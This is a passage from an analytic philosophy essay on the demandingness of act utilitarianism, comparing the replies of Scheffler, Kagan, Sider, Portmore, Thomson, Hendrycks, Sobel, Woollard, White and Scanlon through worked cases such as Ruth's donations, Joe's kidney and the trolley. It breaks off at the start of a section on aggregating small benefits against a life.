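A person may choose any option unless a better one would give other people more than M times what she would lose by switching to it, where M is the weight she may give her own interests relative to theirs. If M is 1, this is the act utilitarian's test. She may always do what is best, so if she gives more than the rule demands, she goes beyond her duty.

If M is 10, Urmson's soldier may keep clear of the grenade when it threatens five men, because their lives count for less than his own life multiplied by ten, but he must cover it when it threatens eleven. An M of 10 does not let Ruth keep any more of her money. On the earlier assumptions about her, strangers gain so much from it that she would need a far larger multiplier.

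| Ruth spends on herself | Lives saved in a year | Smallest M that permits it |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 0 | about 1,900 |
| $40,000 | 4.4 | about 1,200 |
| $24,000 | 8.0 | about 210 |
| $20,000 | 8.2 | 1 |

If M is 1,500, Ruth may live on $40,000, but the soldier may also let 1,500 people die to save himself. No value of M fits both the belief that he must die to save a thousand and the belief that Ruth may keep $40,000. In *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory*, Tim Mulgan raised a new objection to Scheffler's account and argued for a prerogative without a fixed proportion between costs and benefits. Scheffler regarded the mathematical precision as artificial. He left open how large M should be, and whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them.

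Kagan doubted that Scheffler had given any reason for having a prerogative. The fact that people care more about their own projects than an impartial observer would doesn't show that they may act accordingly, and an argument of that form would soon justify whatever people are inclined to do. Kagan thought a better defence might be that people lack the motivation that a duty to do the most good would require, or that the commitments and close relationships a prerogative protects are valuable enough to justify it. He wasn't sure that either would work.

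### The rich uncle

Kagan also thought that Scheffler's rule permits too much, because it weighs others' losses against the agent's gains in the same way whether she causes those losses or merely fails to prevent them. Most people believe they need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. Kagan argued that if M is large enough to justify keeping the money, it is also large enough to justify killing a rich uncle to inherit the same amount.

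In Ruth's case, either sum is worth about a twentieth of a good year to her. If M is 1,500, that counts as 75 years, more than the 50 years of life someone else would lose, so she may keep her savings and may also kill her uncle. If M is 10, it counts as half a year, and she may do neither. Most people would say that she may keep the money but must not kill for it, and no value of M gives that answer.

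Scheffler replied in "Prerogatives Without Restrictions", a 1992 essay that he added to the revised edition of his book. He first argued that the two cases differ in what the agent loses. Giving up money one already has usually hurts more than going without money one never had. A murderer who inherits also faces fear, shame and the risk of prison, and may well end up worse off. Ruth therefore loses much less by sparing her uncle than by paying to save the stranger, so a single value of M can permit her to keep her savings while forbidding the murder.

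Scheffler saw that a killer without a conscience is a problem for this reply. He answered that such a person could still face prison and economic ruin, and may not benefit from the killing anyway. His answer doesn't deal with an heir who is sure of escaping the law. The reply also seems to give the wrong reason for sparing the uncle, since most people think the harm to him is what matters, however the heir feels afterwards.

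Scheffler also pointed to the harm to everyone else, since a world in which people routinely killed for profit would be far worse than one in which they routinely kept their savings. A single murder does not bring that world about, though, and the prerogative applies to single acts. He suggested that one might judge rules instead, as Hooker does, but admitted that he hadn't explained how to weigh people's own interests against the general good when judging rules.

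His other answer was to restrict the prerogative. Under what he called the no-harm version, people may give their own interests extra weight only if they don't harm others in pursuing ends that fall short of the best. He had proposed this version in his doctoral thesis but dropped it because he thought any reason for it would also support a full constraint, which would forbid harming one person even to save several others from the same harm. He found such constraints paradoxical. By 1992 he had changed his mind about the no-harm version. He argued that bans on harming are easier to teach and obey than duties to prevent harm, and that they fit our natural ideas about who is responsible for what. He thought these were sensible grounds for deciding which of the acts that fall short of the best to permit, and that they didn't imply that harming is wrong when it is for the best.

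This answers the charge that Scheffler's theory can't consistently forbid the murder. But the multiplier now explains only why Ruth may keep her savings, and the ban on killing depends on separate considerations that Scheffler did not regard as conclusive. His theory would still let Ruth kill her uncle if she sent the inheritance to a charity that saved two children with it and nothing else went wrong. That is no worse than what act utilitarians must say, but people who share Kagan's horror at the example will probably want a constraint that forbids the killing even then.

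### Giving up more than others gain

Common sense also lets Ana give her groceries to a friend who would gain less than she would lose, but Scheffler's rule does not. She loses nothing by keeping them, so there is no loss for M to multiply, and the rule requires her to keep them however large M is.

Michael Slote, who proposed satisficing, described a gap between consequentialism and ordinary morality in a 1984 paper on what he called self-other asymmetry. By consequentialist standards, a person does wrong if she ignores a chance to enjoy herself or doesn't bother to avoid a pain, even if nobody else is affected. By ordinary standards, she may be stupid or irrational, but not immoral. Ordinary standards do condemn her if she denies someone else a pleasure or lets them suffer a pain for no reason.

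*Asymmetry and Self-Sacrifice* (Sider 1993) illustrates the point with two cases. In the first, Gallant could go to the cinema and get 5 units of pleasure, but he stays at home and gets none. In the second, Gallant would love to go, but Goofus has a ticket that only Gallant can use and tears it up out of spite. Gallant loses 5 units in both cases, yet only Goofus seems to do wrong.

In the first case, Gallant doesn't want the pleasure of the film, so a utilitarian who counts satisfied desires instead of pleasure can let him stay at home. Sider replied with a case in which Gallant badly wants to see the film but stays at home anyway. That is odd but still not wrong, and it would still be wrong for Goofus to keep him from going. Counting desires also forbids too much in the first case, because it would make it wrong for Gallant to see a film he doesn't feel like seeing.

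Sider proposed Self/Other Utilitarianism to let people ignore their own welfare and do the most good for everyone else, without requiring them to do so. He rejected such a requirement because it would oblige him to undergo great pain to spare someone a minor inconvenience. His principle ranks an agent's possible acts, and the ranking can differ from one agent to another.

- One act ranks above another, for a given agent, if and only if (i) it produces more welfare in total, and (ii) it produces more welfare for everyone other than that agent.
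- An act is right if and only if no alternative ranks above it.

Sider stated it in terms of pleasure minus pain for simplicity, but said it works with other accounts of welfare. Gallant may stay at home, because going out would do nothing for anyone else and so fails clause (ii). Goofus must hand over the ticket, because doing so satisfies both clauses. Ana may give her groceries to her friend.

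Sider's principle doesn't make utilitarianism any less demanding, though. If others gain more from a sacrifice than the agent loses, making it produces more total welfare, and more welfare for others, than refusing does. The principle therefore requires a sacrifice whenever B is greater than C, just as act utilitarianism does, and it requires the soldier to cover the grenade.

Splawn (2001), in *The Self-other Asymmetry and Act-utilitarianism*, called Sider's theory the best attempt he knew of to combine the self-other asymmetry with act utilitarianism, but argued that it fails and that no theory still recognizable as act utilitarianism can succeed. Ashford (2009), in *A Response to Splawn*, replied that Sider's principle does tell people to maximize everyone's welfare except their own, but agreed that it misses some basic intuitions about self and others.

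Like Sider's theory, Douglas Portmore's uses two rankings and forbids an act only if some alternative beats it on both, but the rankings themselves are different. Portmore ranks acts by how much moral reason the agent has to do them, and again by how much reason she has all things considered. A person's own interests give her non-moral reasons, which count only in the second ranking, where they can stop a moral reason from becoming a requirement. A review of Portmore's 2011 book *Commonsense Consequentialism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews follows his argument from act utilitarianism to this dual-ranking structure.

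In a simple version, the moral ranking is based on other people's welfare, and the overall ranking adds the agent's own welfare multiplied by M. The table applies these theories to Ana's original choice, in which her gifts go to the clinic, and sets M at 3 for Scheffler and Portmore.

| What Ana gives | Act utilitarianism | Scheffler | Sider | Portmore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Wrong | Allowed | Wrong | Allowed |
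| Half the holiday money | Wrong | Allowed | Wrong | Allowed |
| All the holiday money | Required | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| All of it, and her grocery money | Wrong | Wrong | Allowed | Allowed |

Only the view in the last column lets Ana do either too little or too much by utilitarian standards. Portmore's distinction also gives the moderate a reply to Kagan, who asked how a loss could excuse a person from helping without making it a mistake to help. On Portmore's view, the loss isn't a moral reason against helping, so the rescuer makes no moral mistake. She may still be acting against the balance of all her reasons, unless the two sides are close enough that she has sufficient reason for either. Kagan could fairly say that this makes some heroes irrational. The simple version also gets its permission to refuse from M, so it shares Scheffler's difficulties about how large M should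 be and about the uncle.

### Saving one child when two cost the same

In Joe Horton's case of the collapsing building, where saving either one child or both would cost you your arms, Scheffler's rule gives the verdicts most people want. It lets you stay out if the loss of your arms, multiplied by M, is at least as great as the loss of two lives. It doesn't let you save only one child, because saving the other as well would add no cost for M to multiply.

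Scheffler's rule also handles Slater's version, in which the second child has a cold that you would catch. The rule compares the extra good of saving the second child with what you would additionally lose, so even if M is 1,500, you must save both unless the cold would take more than about twelve good days from you. Portmore's theory gives the same results in both versions. Sider's theory requires you to save both children in the first place, provided their lives outweigh your arms.

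Horton noticed that the ordinary verdicts also create a puzzle. If saving neither child is permissible and saving only one is wrong, it seems to follow that you ought to save neither rather than only one. But suppose you dislike one of the children and are willing to lose your arms only to save the other. Surely it is not true that you ought to let both die.

Horton's solution depends on what you are willing to do. Someone who isn't willing to lose her arms may stay out. Someone who is willing to lose them for one child can't cite that loss as a reason not to save both, so she ought to save both, and if she won't, she ought at least to save the one. Theron Pummer, in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019), raises two objections. Everyone who makes a sacrifice was willing to make it, so on Horton's account nobody who helps others at a cost has ever done more than her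 duty. The account also requires less of selfish people. If two people stay outside, one torn and half-ready to go in and the other never tempted, only the first does wrong.

Pummer rejected the inference that if one act is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to do the first rather than the second. In his main example, one button saves a hundred children, and another saves the same hundred and also prevents a different child from losing a foot. Pressing either button will kill you painfully. You may press neither, but it would be wrong to press the first, because the second does more good for the same sacrifice. If the inference were valid, someone who was not going to press the second button ought to let the hundred children die. Pummer thought this absurd. He proposed instead that a person who is not going to do the best thing may do the next best, or nothing.

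That seems right about the hundred children, and it still lets a person go beyond duty. It has the slightly awkward result that pressing the first button is wrong, yet permissible given that you won't press the second. But people often reason this way about promises. Someone who promised to help a friend move and isn't going to turn up should at least call him, although she should have turned up.

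Horton and Pummer (2017), in *Effective altruism for everyone*, applied the puzzle to charity. If it is wrong to sacrifice an arm to save one stranger when the same sacrifice would save five, then plausibly anyone who is going to give to charity ought to choose the one that would do the most good with her money. So even if M permits Ruth to give only $20,000, she may not be free to give it to a charity that saves half as many children. This reasoning relies on a general principle that forbids accepting a cost for a smaller good when the same cost would bring a greater one. Horton and Pummer acknowledged that the principle is controversial and offered a weaker one for people who reject it. Under Pummer's conditional permission, a donor who will support only a less effective charity may still give to it rather than keep her money.

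### Turning the trolley on someone else

A runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can switch it to a side track where it will kill one. Most people think he may, and much of the literature on the trolley problem tries to explain why he may kill one person to save five when a surgeon may not. Judith Jarvis Thomson had also thought he may, but in "Turning the Trolley" (2008) she argued that he may not. In a lecture, Kamm (2024) discussed how, on Thomson's new view, the distinction between killing and letting die might eliminate the trolley problem.

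Thomson gave the bystander a third option. Besides doing nothing or turning the trolley onto the one worker, he can turn it onto himself.

1. It would be admirable of him to turn it onto himself, but morality doesn't require it.
2. If he won't pay for the rescue with his own life, he can't decently make the worker pay for it with his.
3. So when he has all three choices, he may not turn the trolley onto the worker.
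4. Taking away the choice of dying himself doesn't make it any more acceptable to kill the worker.

So anyone who would not have turned the trolley on himself may not turn it on someone else, and Thomson thought this applies to nearly all of us. Simkulet (2023), in *Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation*, explains the thought behind step 2 by asking how the bystander could force on the worker a sacrifice that the bystander himself was unwilling to make. A student summary from Oxford University Press describes this as making another person bear the burden of one's own good deed. When experimenters gave ordinary people the three choices, their answers were divided.

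On Scheffler's theory, step 1 holds, since the bystander may refuse to die for five people if M is 10. But step 2 fails. The worker's death is impartially no worse than the bystander's, so turning the trolley onto the worker is among the best things he can do, and it requires little sacrifice from him. Unless the distress of killing somebody is very great, doing nothing is wrong, and he must kill the worker or die himself. The no-harm version gives the same result, because it forbids harming someone only when doing so leads to a less than best outcome. Sider's and Portmore's principles also allow him to kill the worker. To reach Thomson's conclusion, a theory has to add a constraint against killing, or at least a rule against imposing on others a sacrifice one won't make oneself.

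Step 2 is persuasive when the bystander really could sacrifice himself. If he kills the worker instead, he looks like someone who won't lend a friend his own money but steals a stranger's to lend. Step 4 is weaker because it assumes that an act that is wrong with three choices available stays wrong when one of the others is removed. The two children in the collapsing building are a counterexample. Saving only one is wrong if you could save both at no greater risk to yourself, but it would be heroic if the other were already safe. In the same way, killing the worker might be wrong only because the bystander could have taken the worker's place.

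Thomson could answer that the objection to killing the worker doesn't depend on what else the bystander could do, because the worker has not agreed to die for the five and is as free to refuse as the bystander is. This argument seems stronger, and it applies even to a bystander who would gladly have died. But it rests on the worker's right not to be killed, which someone who already thinks the bystander may turn the trolley will dispute. Asking what the bystander himself would have sacrificed adds little to the argument.

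### Eigenism

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a theory that extends special weight to friends and family as well as to oneself. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, devised it first for AI systems, which can copy themselves and merge, and he argues against impartial theories partly because he thinks they would favour replacing humanity with happier machines. He then applies the theory to people. An agent should choose the outcome with the greatest sum of

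connectedness × welfare,

taken over every being that has welfare. Connectedness, a number from 0 to 1, is the share of the agent's "pattern" that a being carries, meaning the agent's memories, values, relationships and history. If several beings carry the same piece of the pattern, they divide the credit for it. A husband who remembers things about the agent that nobody else knows gets a lot of credit, while a stranger who merely speaks the same language splits the credit for it with everyone else who does.

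Eigenism becomes egoism if connectedness is 1 for the agent and 0 for everyone else, and utilitarianism if connectedness is the same for everyone. Hendrycks notes that Scheffler's view corresponds roughly to a weight of M + 1 for the agent and 1 for everyone else. But Scheffler treats partiality as permission to do less than the best, while Hendrycks considers the partial choice the best and most rational one. Eigenism is therefore incompatible with premise 3 but keeps a version of premise 1. On this view, people should not make sacrifices that fail its test, and no act goes beyond duty.

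Hendrycks estimated the weights for a representative person with a spouse and one child. Dividing the person's own weight, 0.577, by another being's weight shows how much that being must gain before the person should give up one good day.

| Who gains | Weight | Gain needed for each good day the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 0.093 | 6 days |
| Only child | 0.085 | 7 days |
| Best friend | 0.020 | 29 days |
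| Family dog | 0.0038 | 5 months |
| Colleague | 0.0026 | 7 months |
| Acquaintance | 0.00011 | 14 years |
| Stranger from the same culture | 7.5 × 10⁻¹² | 210 million years |
| Foreign stranger | 6.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.5 billion years |

The theory therefore requires fairly small sacrifices for the people closest to the agent if they gain several times as much as she loses, but it rarely requires large ones, even for them. Suppose a mother with 40 good years ahead of her could die to save a child with 70. Her years come to about 23 on Hendrycks's scale and the child's to about 6, so by these weights she should live. This holds even if grief would make the rest of her life only half as good. Many parents would disagree, and few people would call a mother irrational for saving her child.

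Hendrycks says his theory reasonably limits what it demands because strangers count for less but never for nothing. He allows that a small sacrifice may be worth making to prevent a catastrophe for someone in one's community, and that a policy that helps millions may be worth some inconvenience. His weights barely support either claim. To save a drowning child from her own culture who would live another 50 good years, the agent should give up at most about a fiftieth of a second of good life. For a policy that gave a million foreigners a good year each, she should give up about half a minute. Ruth's first donated dollar takes two or three minutes from her and gives others about four days, but under his weights her loss counts about 400 million times as much as their gain.

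A commenter on *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a thread on a forum for effective altruists, objected that these estimates give the family dog about 75% of the weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. The figure is slightly higher in the table in Hendrycks's appendix, about 78%, because the dog's weight is 0.0038 and the 7.8 billion foreign strangers have a combined weight of 0.0049. A dog may be capable of less welfare than a person, which would reduce its share of the total. But for equal amounts of welfare, one good day for the dog counts as much as about eighteen and a half good hours for every one of those strangers. The weights in the table also add up to 1, so the agent's own weight of 0.577 is greater than everyone else's combined, including her family's.

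Hendrycks calls the estimates illustrative and says they rest on informed guesses about how much time people spend together and how quickly its influence fades. Better guesses would still give each stranger very little weight, because the weights must add up to 1 and there are billions of strangers. Even if foreign strangers received all the weight the agent doesn't keep for herself, her weight would still be about ten billion times that of any one of them. It would have to fall to about 2,300 times a foreign child's weight before she owed that child a single dollar.

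Hendrycks gives the passer-by another reason to save the child in the pond. If she walked on, her neighbours would think badly of her and she would feel guilty, and both would lower the sum she is trying to increase. That may be enough to make her wade in. But he criticizes egoists for saying that a parent should save her child only to spare herself grief, and his own theory gives the passer-by almost the same kind of reason to save a stranger's child.

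## Whether a cost you must bear counts for more than a cost others are left with

Scheffler's multiplier lets Ruth, the accountant, keep her savings even though children die whom her money would have saved. Every theory that requires less of her has a similar result, because someone else may go without the help she is allowed to withhold. Critics who call utilitarianism too demanding count what Ruth would lose by giving, but seldom what the children lose if she doesn't. David Sobel, in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* (2007), argues that the size of the losses can't justify counting this way.

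### Joe and Sally

Joe has two healthy kidneys and could lead a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of his. Most people think Joe would be generous to give her a kidney but doesn't have to. Act utilitarianism requires him to, and critics say this is too much to require of him.

Sobel imagines Sally making the same complaint about a theory that lets Joe refuse. Suppose Joe would lose the equivalent of 5 good years by giving up the kidney, and Sally would lose 40 without it.

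| Moral rule | Joe loses | Sally loses |
|---|---|---|
| Joe must give Sally a kidney | 5 years | 0 |
| Joe may refuse, and does | 0 | 40 years |

People who raise the demandingness objection count a loss heavily against a theory if the theory requires someone to take it on, and much less if the theory merely allows it to happen to someone. Scheffler's rule lets Joe refuse if M is at least 8. If we instead measured how demanding a rule is by the largest loss anyone suffers when people follow it, this rule would be eight times as demanding as the one that makes him give. Act utilitarians reject the distinction between required and allowed losses, so the objection persuades only people who already disagree with them about it.

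Sobel's complaint is that the objection needs an anti-utilitarian premise, not that it reaches an anti-utilitarian conclusion, which any argument against the theory must do. He makes the same point about satisficing, which looks less demanding than act utilitarianism only to someone who ignores the people it leaves without help. Case also denied that satisficing is less demanding, but on the ground that it leaves people's reasons for giving as strong as before.

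Sobel grants that we can use "demands" to mean only what a theory requires, but he replies that we would still need to know why demands in this narrow sense matter more than other losses. Murphy also rejects the demandingness objection, but he held that losses resulting from what a theory merely permits are not among its demands. Sobel asks us to imagine a theory that agrees with common sense except that it lets anyone do whatever they like to Joe. It doesn't require anyone to hurt him, but he could fairly complain that it is very hard on him.

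Sobel's argument works only when someone stands to lose at least as much as the helper. If Joe had to give up a kidney to spare a great many people a headache each, none of them would have a complaint like Sally's. A critic who relied on such cases would be objecting to aggregation, which is a separate dispute.

In *Understanding the Demandingness Objection* (2020), Sobel argues only against an ambitious version of the objection, on which asking too much is itself what is wrong with a theory. He does not refute a modest version, on which our judgement that Joe may refuse is evidence that the theory has gone wrong somewhere, and he gives a powerful example in its favour. Harriet Tubman, who had escaped from slavery, went back to Maryland between 13 and 19 times and brought out between 70 and 300 people, despite her seizures and the reward for her capture. She could probably have made one more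 journey, so by act utilitarian standards she did wrong, but Sobel thinks it would be outrageous to tell her so.

The modest version is enough for a reductio, because a critic can reject premise 1 based on Tubman's case without knowing why she was free to stop.

### Costs over a whole life

Joe would give up a kidney once, while Ruth could go on giving for her whole career. Perhaps the objection is about how much a theory requires of people over a lifetime. Most theories require large sacrifices occasionally, but act utilitarianism requires them nearly all the time.

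Sobel first points out that a full count of what happens to a person under a theory includes what she gains from other people's sacrifices. Suppose one person in ten will need a kidney and one in ten will have to give one, with the losses in the table. Before a person knows whether she will be in either group, a duty to give takes half a good year from her on average and gives her four. If everyone obeyed act utilitarianism, the average life would go at least as well as under any other theory, as long as the number of people stayed the same. Complaining only about what one gives up would be like objecting to a tax code while ignoring what the taxes pay for.

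Ruth can answer that she isn't average. She is healthy and well paid, and she already knows that she would mostly be giving. The objection then has to count only what it costs a person to obey a theory's requirements, which Sobel calls the theory's compliance cost. He concedes that, in the world as it is, act utilitarianism's compliance costs are much higher than its rivals'. It usually takes little effort to avoid killing anybody and a great deal to prevent every death one could prevent. One might even hope that this difference explains why causing a death is worse than allowing it. But this measure again leaves out what the children lose if Ruth keeps her money, and a child who dies of malaria at three loses nearly a whole lifetime.

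Some critics object less to the total sacrifice utilitarianism demands than to its demands never stopping. Sobel imagines them asking for an occasional weekend off from morality. People without food or medicine get no break from their hardship either, so this version of the objection also depends on the assumption that the helper's burden matters more than theirs.

Sobel's concession also depends on how the world happens to be. York (2024), in *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness*, proposes judging a theory by what it would demand across other possible worlds, and suggests that commonsense morality might be extremely demanding in many of them. If most people's kidneys failed at forty, for example, they could lose half their lives under a ban on taking a stranger's kidney by force. If a critic insists that only the actual world matters, a utilitarian can reply, with Railton, that utilitarianism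 is so disruptive because of the state of that world.

### What it can cost not to harm

The ban on taking kidneys by force can require a great sacrifice even in the actual world. Sally may not kidnap Joe and take one of his kidneys, even though she will die without it. She loses 40 good years by obeying, while Joe would lose only five by giving, yet almost nobody thinks the ban is too demanding. *Care and demandingness*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives a similar case. A driver is racing to hospital to save his own life and can get there in time only by running someone over. Most people think he must let himself die.

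Kagan and Murphy had both argued against the demandingness objection that if a large loss excuses people from helping but doesn't excuse harming others, the size of the loss can't explain the difference. Murphy thought the objection must be "parasitic on some different and unrelated ground". Sobel regards his own argument as more basic, because Kagan and Murphy considered only losses to the person who has to act, not those to the person who goes without help.

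Sobel concludes that the objection rests on the distinction between causing and allowing harm, and that worries about the size of the demands are "merely along for the ride". That goes too far, because the size of the loss matters too. If Joe could save Sally by telephoning an ambulance, nearly everyone would say that he must. He would be allowing her to die whether he refused to call or refused to give the kidney, so the size of his loss, not the distinction, explains why he must call but needn't give the kidney. On the ordinary view, a big enough loss excuses a person from helping, but the reasons against harming people are strong enough to hold even when the loss is her own life. Sobel has shown that the objection can't rest on cost alone and that its defenders owe an argument for treating harm differently, but he hasn't shown that they can't give one.

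### Whether losses people choose are special

Fiona Woollard tries to supply what Sobel asks for. Her *Dimensions of Demandingness* (2016) describes three sets of cases in which people seem to treat some costs differently from others, and explains each set by a different dimension of the objection. She understands the basic complaint to be that a theory requires more than we can reasonably expect people to choose to do. This would explain why we focus on Joe and not Sally. Joe has to choose to give up his kidney, while Sally's illness will kill her whatever she chooses.

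Sobel thinks this is the best reply available, but objects that Woollard's account depends on a particular view of what people have reason to do. If Sally's need gives Joe a very strong reason to help, we might reasonably expect him to give the kidney. If people have reason to do only what serves their own aims, a morality that fitted their reasons would ask almost nothing of the selfish. Woollard needs a view between these, on which people have good reason to favour themselves, but not so much that morality demands almost nothing.

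His other point is that Sally does have a choice to make. She must choose to leave Joe's kidney alone, and she will die as a result. If we can reasonably expect that of her, but can't reasonably expect Joe to give up a kidney, then the reasons against causing a loss must be far stronger than the reasons to prevent one. Woollard may well believe that they are, but Sobel says the objection has to assume this distinction.

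Counting only the losses people impose on themselves has some odd results. A moral code that told people to take each other's kidneys by force, instead of asking them to give up their own, would be less demanding because nobody would have to choose to lose anything, but it would obviously be worse. In a society that watched people closely and punished the selfish, people would lose more by refusing to help, so the extra loss from helping would be smaller and act utilitarianism would count as less demanding. And if Joe had promised Sally the kidney, he would lose just as much by giving it, but he could hardly complain that morality asks too much by requiring him to keep his word. Woollard can accept some of this, since she thinks the objection has more than one dimension.

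Brian McElwee agrees that the costs that matter are those a theory requires people to bear. In *Demandingness objections in ethics*, he also argues that the objection applies to what a theory requires and, for the most part, not to how it ranks acts. A consequentialist could therefore keep the same ranking and avoid the objection by requiring less, as satisficers try to do. His later paper *Cost and psychological difficulty* (2022) adds that an act can be demanding because it is psychologically hard, whatever its effect on the agent's welfare. He uses this to explain why people may favour themselves and their families, and why someone may put her short-term good before her long-term good. Chappell's limit on willpower rests on a similar idea.

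Stephen White's *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (2017) raises several objections to tying duties to how hard people find them. He points out that the difficulty of a sacrifice depends partly on whether we already believe we have to make it. It also depends on our upbringing and the customs around us, which a moral theory ought to be able to criticize. If children grew up expecting to give a kidney to anyone who needed one, Joe might find donating no harder than paying his taxes. Many clear duties are also hard. People find it very difficult to disobey evil orders from someone in authority, and they still ought to disobey. McElwee could answer that difficulty matters without necessarily cancelling a duty, especially a duty not to take part in evil. But then he needs a reason why it should count for more when Joe is deciding whether to help.

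White also asks whether there is a fixed limit to what morality can require. If there is, a person who has reached it has no further duty, however many people are dying and however easily she could save them. If there isn't, the critic has to argue that particular sacrifices are too large for the good they do. To defend Ruth's buying new shoes, the critic has to go beyond saying that morality must leave room for them and claim that they matter more than the medicine the money would have bought. White thinks few people would find that claim convincing.

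Garrett Cullity's argument doesn't depend on comparing losses. He accepts that failing to give to people far away is wrong for the same reason as failing to save someone nearby, but denies that this leads to severe demands. He argues that some fundamentally important goods are available only to people whose lives aren't devoted to helping others. Friendship is a plausible example. If Ruth should save a child partly so that the child can grow up and have close friends, it would be strange if Ruth did wrong by having them herself. An act utilitarian can accept that friendship is good for both of them and reply that a child who dies loses all chance of it. Cullity's argument is better at showing that Ruth may have a life of her own than at showing how much of her pay she may spend on it.

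### Answering for other people's lives

White thinks critics of utilitarianism have misdescribed their own complaint. He imagines a woman with a decent salary who hates her job, gives a sizable share of her pay to charity, and wants to leave and write novels. Act utilitarianism tells her to stay, work longer hours and give more. White thinks the real problem is that she has to justify her choice of career against every other way she might have lived and everyone she might have helped, rather than the more obvious one that she loses the career she wants. She would have to justify her choice even if the theory turned out to permit her to write.

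His argument relies on the idea of being answerable for something, which means that other people can ask for your reasons and judge you by them. When a swimmer drowns because nobody was watching, the lifeguard has to answer for it. The sunbathers don't, although they were just as inattentive, because they had no duty to watch. If act utilitarianism is true, everyone always has a duty like the lifeguard's toward everyone they could help.

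White describes this as a burden in its own right. A doctor with one bed in intensive care gives it to the patient who needs it most, and the other patient gets worse. She made the right decision and nobody blames her, but she may still feel that his decline is partly her doing. Doctors accept this as a hard part of their work. Act utilitarianism would put all of us in her position, even when we are deciding whether to see a film.

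This account deals with the problems in the others. A duty not to harm makes people answer only for the harms they cause, so the ban on taking Joe's kidney may leave Sally to die, but it doesn't make her responsible for everyone else's life. Utilitarianism's burden doesn't fall only on the rich, because a very poor person would also have to answer for whatever she could have done for others. And since the complaint isn't about losses of welfare, White doesn't need to set a limit on them. Scheffler's prerogative therefore doesn't answer the complaint. If M is 1,500, Ruth may go to the cinema, but she still has to justify the ticket by weighing her pleasure, multiplied by 1,500, against a child's life.

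White seems right about shoes and cinema tickets. Few people think seeing a film matters so much that a moral theory must protect it, and many would dislike having to defend every small purchase. He is less convincing about Joe, who knows that Sally will die without his kidney and surely owes her some explanation if he refuses. "I would be much worse off" seems a good explanation, and it appeals to the cost Joe would bear.

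Sobel's challenge also applies here. The sunbathers don't have to answer for the drowning because they had no duty to watch, so we can't tell that utilitarianism makes people answer for too much unless we already know that they have fewer duties than it implies. White could reply that the burden of being answerable is itself a reason for people to have fewer duties, but Sally might then ask why Joe's burden of explaining himself should weigh more than her death. White doesn't claim to have shown that the objection succeeds, only that this is what people who make it have in mind.

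Carlsmith likewise thinks people resist the idea that morality should fill their whole lives more than they resist large sacrifices in emergencies. But he doubts that we can expect morality to be undemanding, just as we can't expect a storm to stay away because it would spoil a canoe trip. If someone's true love is waiting at the top of a mountain, a hard climb doesn't make love less valuable. He thinks the same holds for helping others if people help because they care about them, and whether a sacrifice is worth making then depends on what is at stake. He also warns against making extreme sacrifices because of an abstract argument, since people burn out and are often wrong about what will help. A limit on demands makes more sense to him if moral rules are an arrangement people make with one another, like a tax system, because few would accept a tax that took nearly everything.

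### Contractualism

The best-known theory of that kind is T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractualists look for principles that no one can reasonably reject, rather than principles that everyone would agree to. A person's reasons for rejecting a principle usually include the burden it would place on her. Contractualists compare these reasons one person at a time instead of adding them up, so Joe would never have to die to cure a million headaches.

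This doesn't obviously help Joe against Sally. He would lose 5 good years under a principle that required him to give, and she would lose 40 under one that let him refuse, so her reason for rejecting his principle looks stronger than his for rejecting hers. Sobel notes that contractualists can avoid this result if they judge whether an objection is reasonable by more than the size of the loss, and he thinks Scanlon does. They might hold, for instance, that Joe has a special claim over his own body. If he does, that claim is what lets him refuse.

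In *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism*, Elizabeth Ashford (2003) argues that contractualist duties to help people in need are not significantly less demanding than utilitarian ones in the current world. She also argues that a plausible utilitarianism would be much less demanding in a better world, while a central feature of contractualism would keep it exceedingly demanding in any world we could realistically bring about.

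Refusing to add up small losses would have this effect. Imagine a rich country with no poverty, where a $20 million treatment would give one sick child 50 more good years. If ten million people who live on $40,000 a year each paid $2, each would lose less than eight minutes of good life, on the assumption used earlier for Ruth. Together they would lose about 144 good years, so under act utilitarianism they should not pay. A contractualist who compared the child with each taxpayer in turn would tell them to pay, and to keep paying for more children until some taxpayer's total loss became serious. Joe might still have a reason to refuse under Scanlon's theory, but anyone who turned to it because utilitarianism is too demanding may be disappointed.

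### Brigid's loss

Luck egalitarianism treats the helper's loss in almost the opposite way from the demandingness objection. Luck egalitarians think it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. In a 2026 article in *Ethics*, David O'Brien asks whether they can say the right thing about people who lose by doing their duty. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen sets out O'Brien's central case in a 2026 *Ethics Discussion* on the philosophy blog PEA Soup.

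Aodh and Brigid see Conor in a river, about to suffer serious harm. Aodh could rescue him at almost no cost to himself, and Brigid at a modest cost. Aodh ought to do it but refuses, so the duty falls to Brigid, who carries it out. She is now somewhat worse off than Aodh, which seems unfair. But luck egalitarianism doesn't condemn the inequality, because she freely chose the rescue and so is not worse off "through no fault or choice" of her own. If she had walked on, Conor would have suffered by bad luck, and his loss would have been unfair under the theory.

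Luck egalitarians could reply that their principle describes only one of the ways an inequality can be unfair. Brigid's loss might be unfair in another way, because Aodh's failure to do his duty gave her one she would not otherwise have had. That is surely part of the truth, and Mira could make a similar complaint to Paul, who left the rescue of the children in the lake to her. But, as Lippert-Rasmussen points out, luck egalitarians generally intend their theory to be complete.

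The answer matters for compensation, because luck egalitarians usually think an unfair disadvantage gives others at least some reason to make up for it. If Brigid's loss is her own choice, she has no such claim, and people who ignore their duties do better under the theory than people who do them. Luck egalitarians could say that a choice doesn't count against someone when morality required it, which would give Brigid a claim. Joe would then have a claim to compensation for the 5 years only if he was morally required to give Sally the kidney. If he was free to refuse and gave it anyway, he would have none, although he did more than Brigid and lost more by it.

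## Whether many small benefits can outweigh a life

Act utilitarianism can also require one person to bear a large loss so that a great many others each gain a little. None of those others would have a complaint like Sally's against Joe, but under premise 2 their gains add up, and enough small gains outweigh a life.

### A life against headaches

Let L be the welfare left in a person's life, and h the welfare a person loses to a mild headache. By premise 2, preventing more than L/h headaches is worth more than the life.

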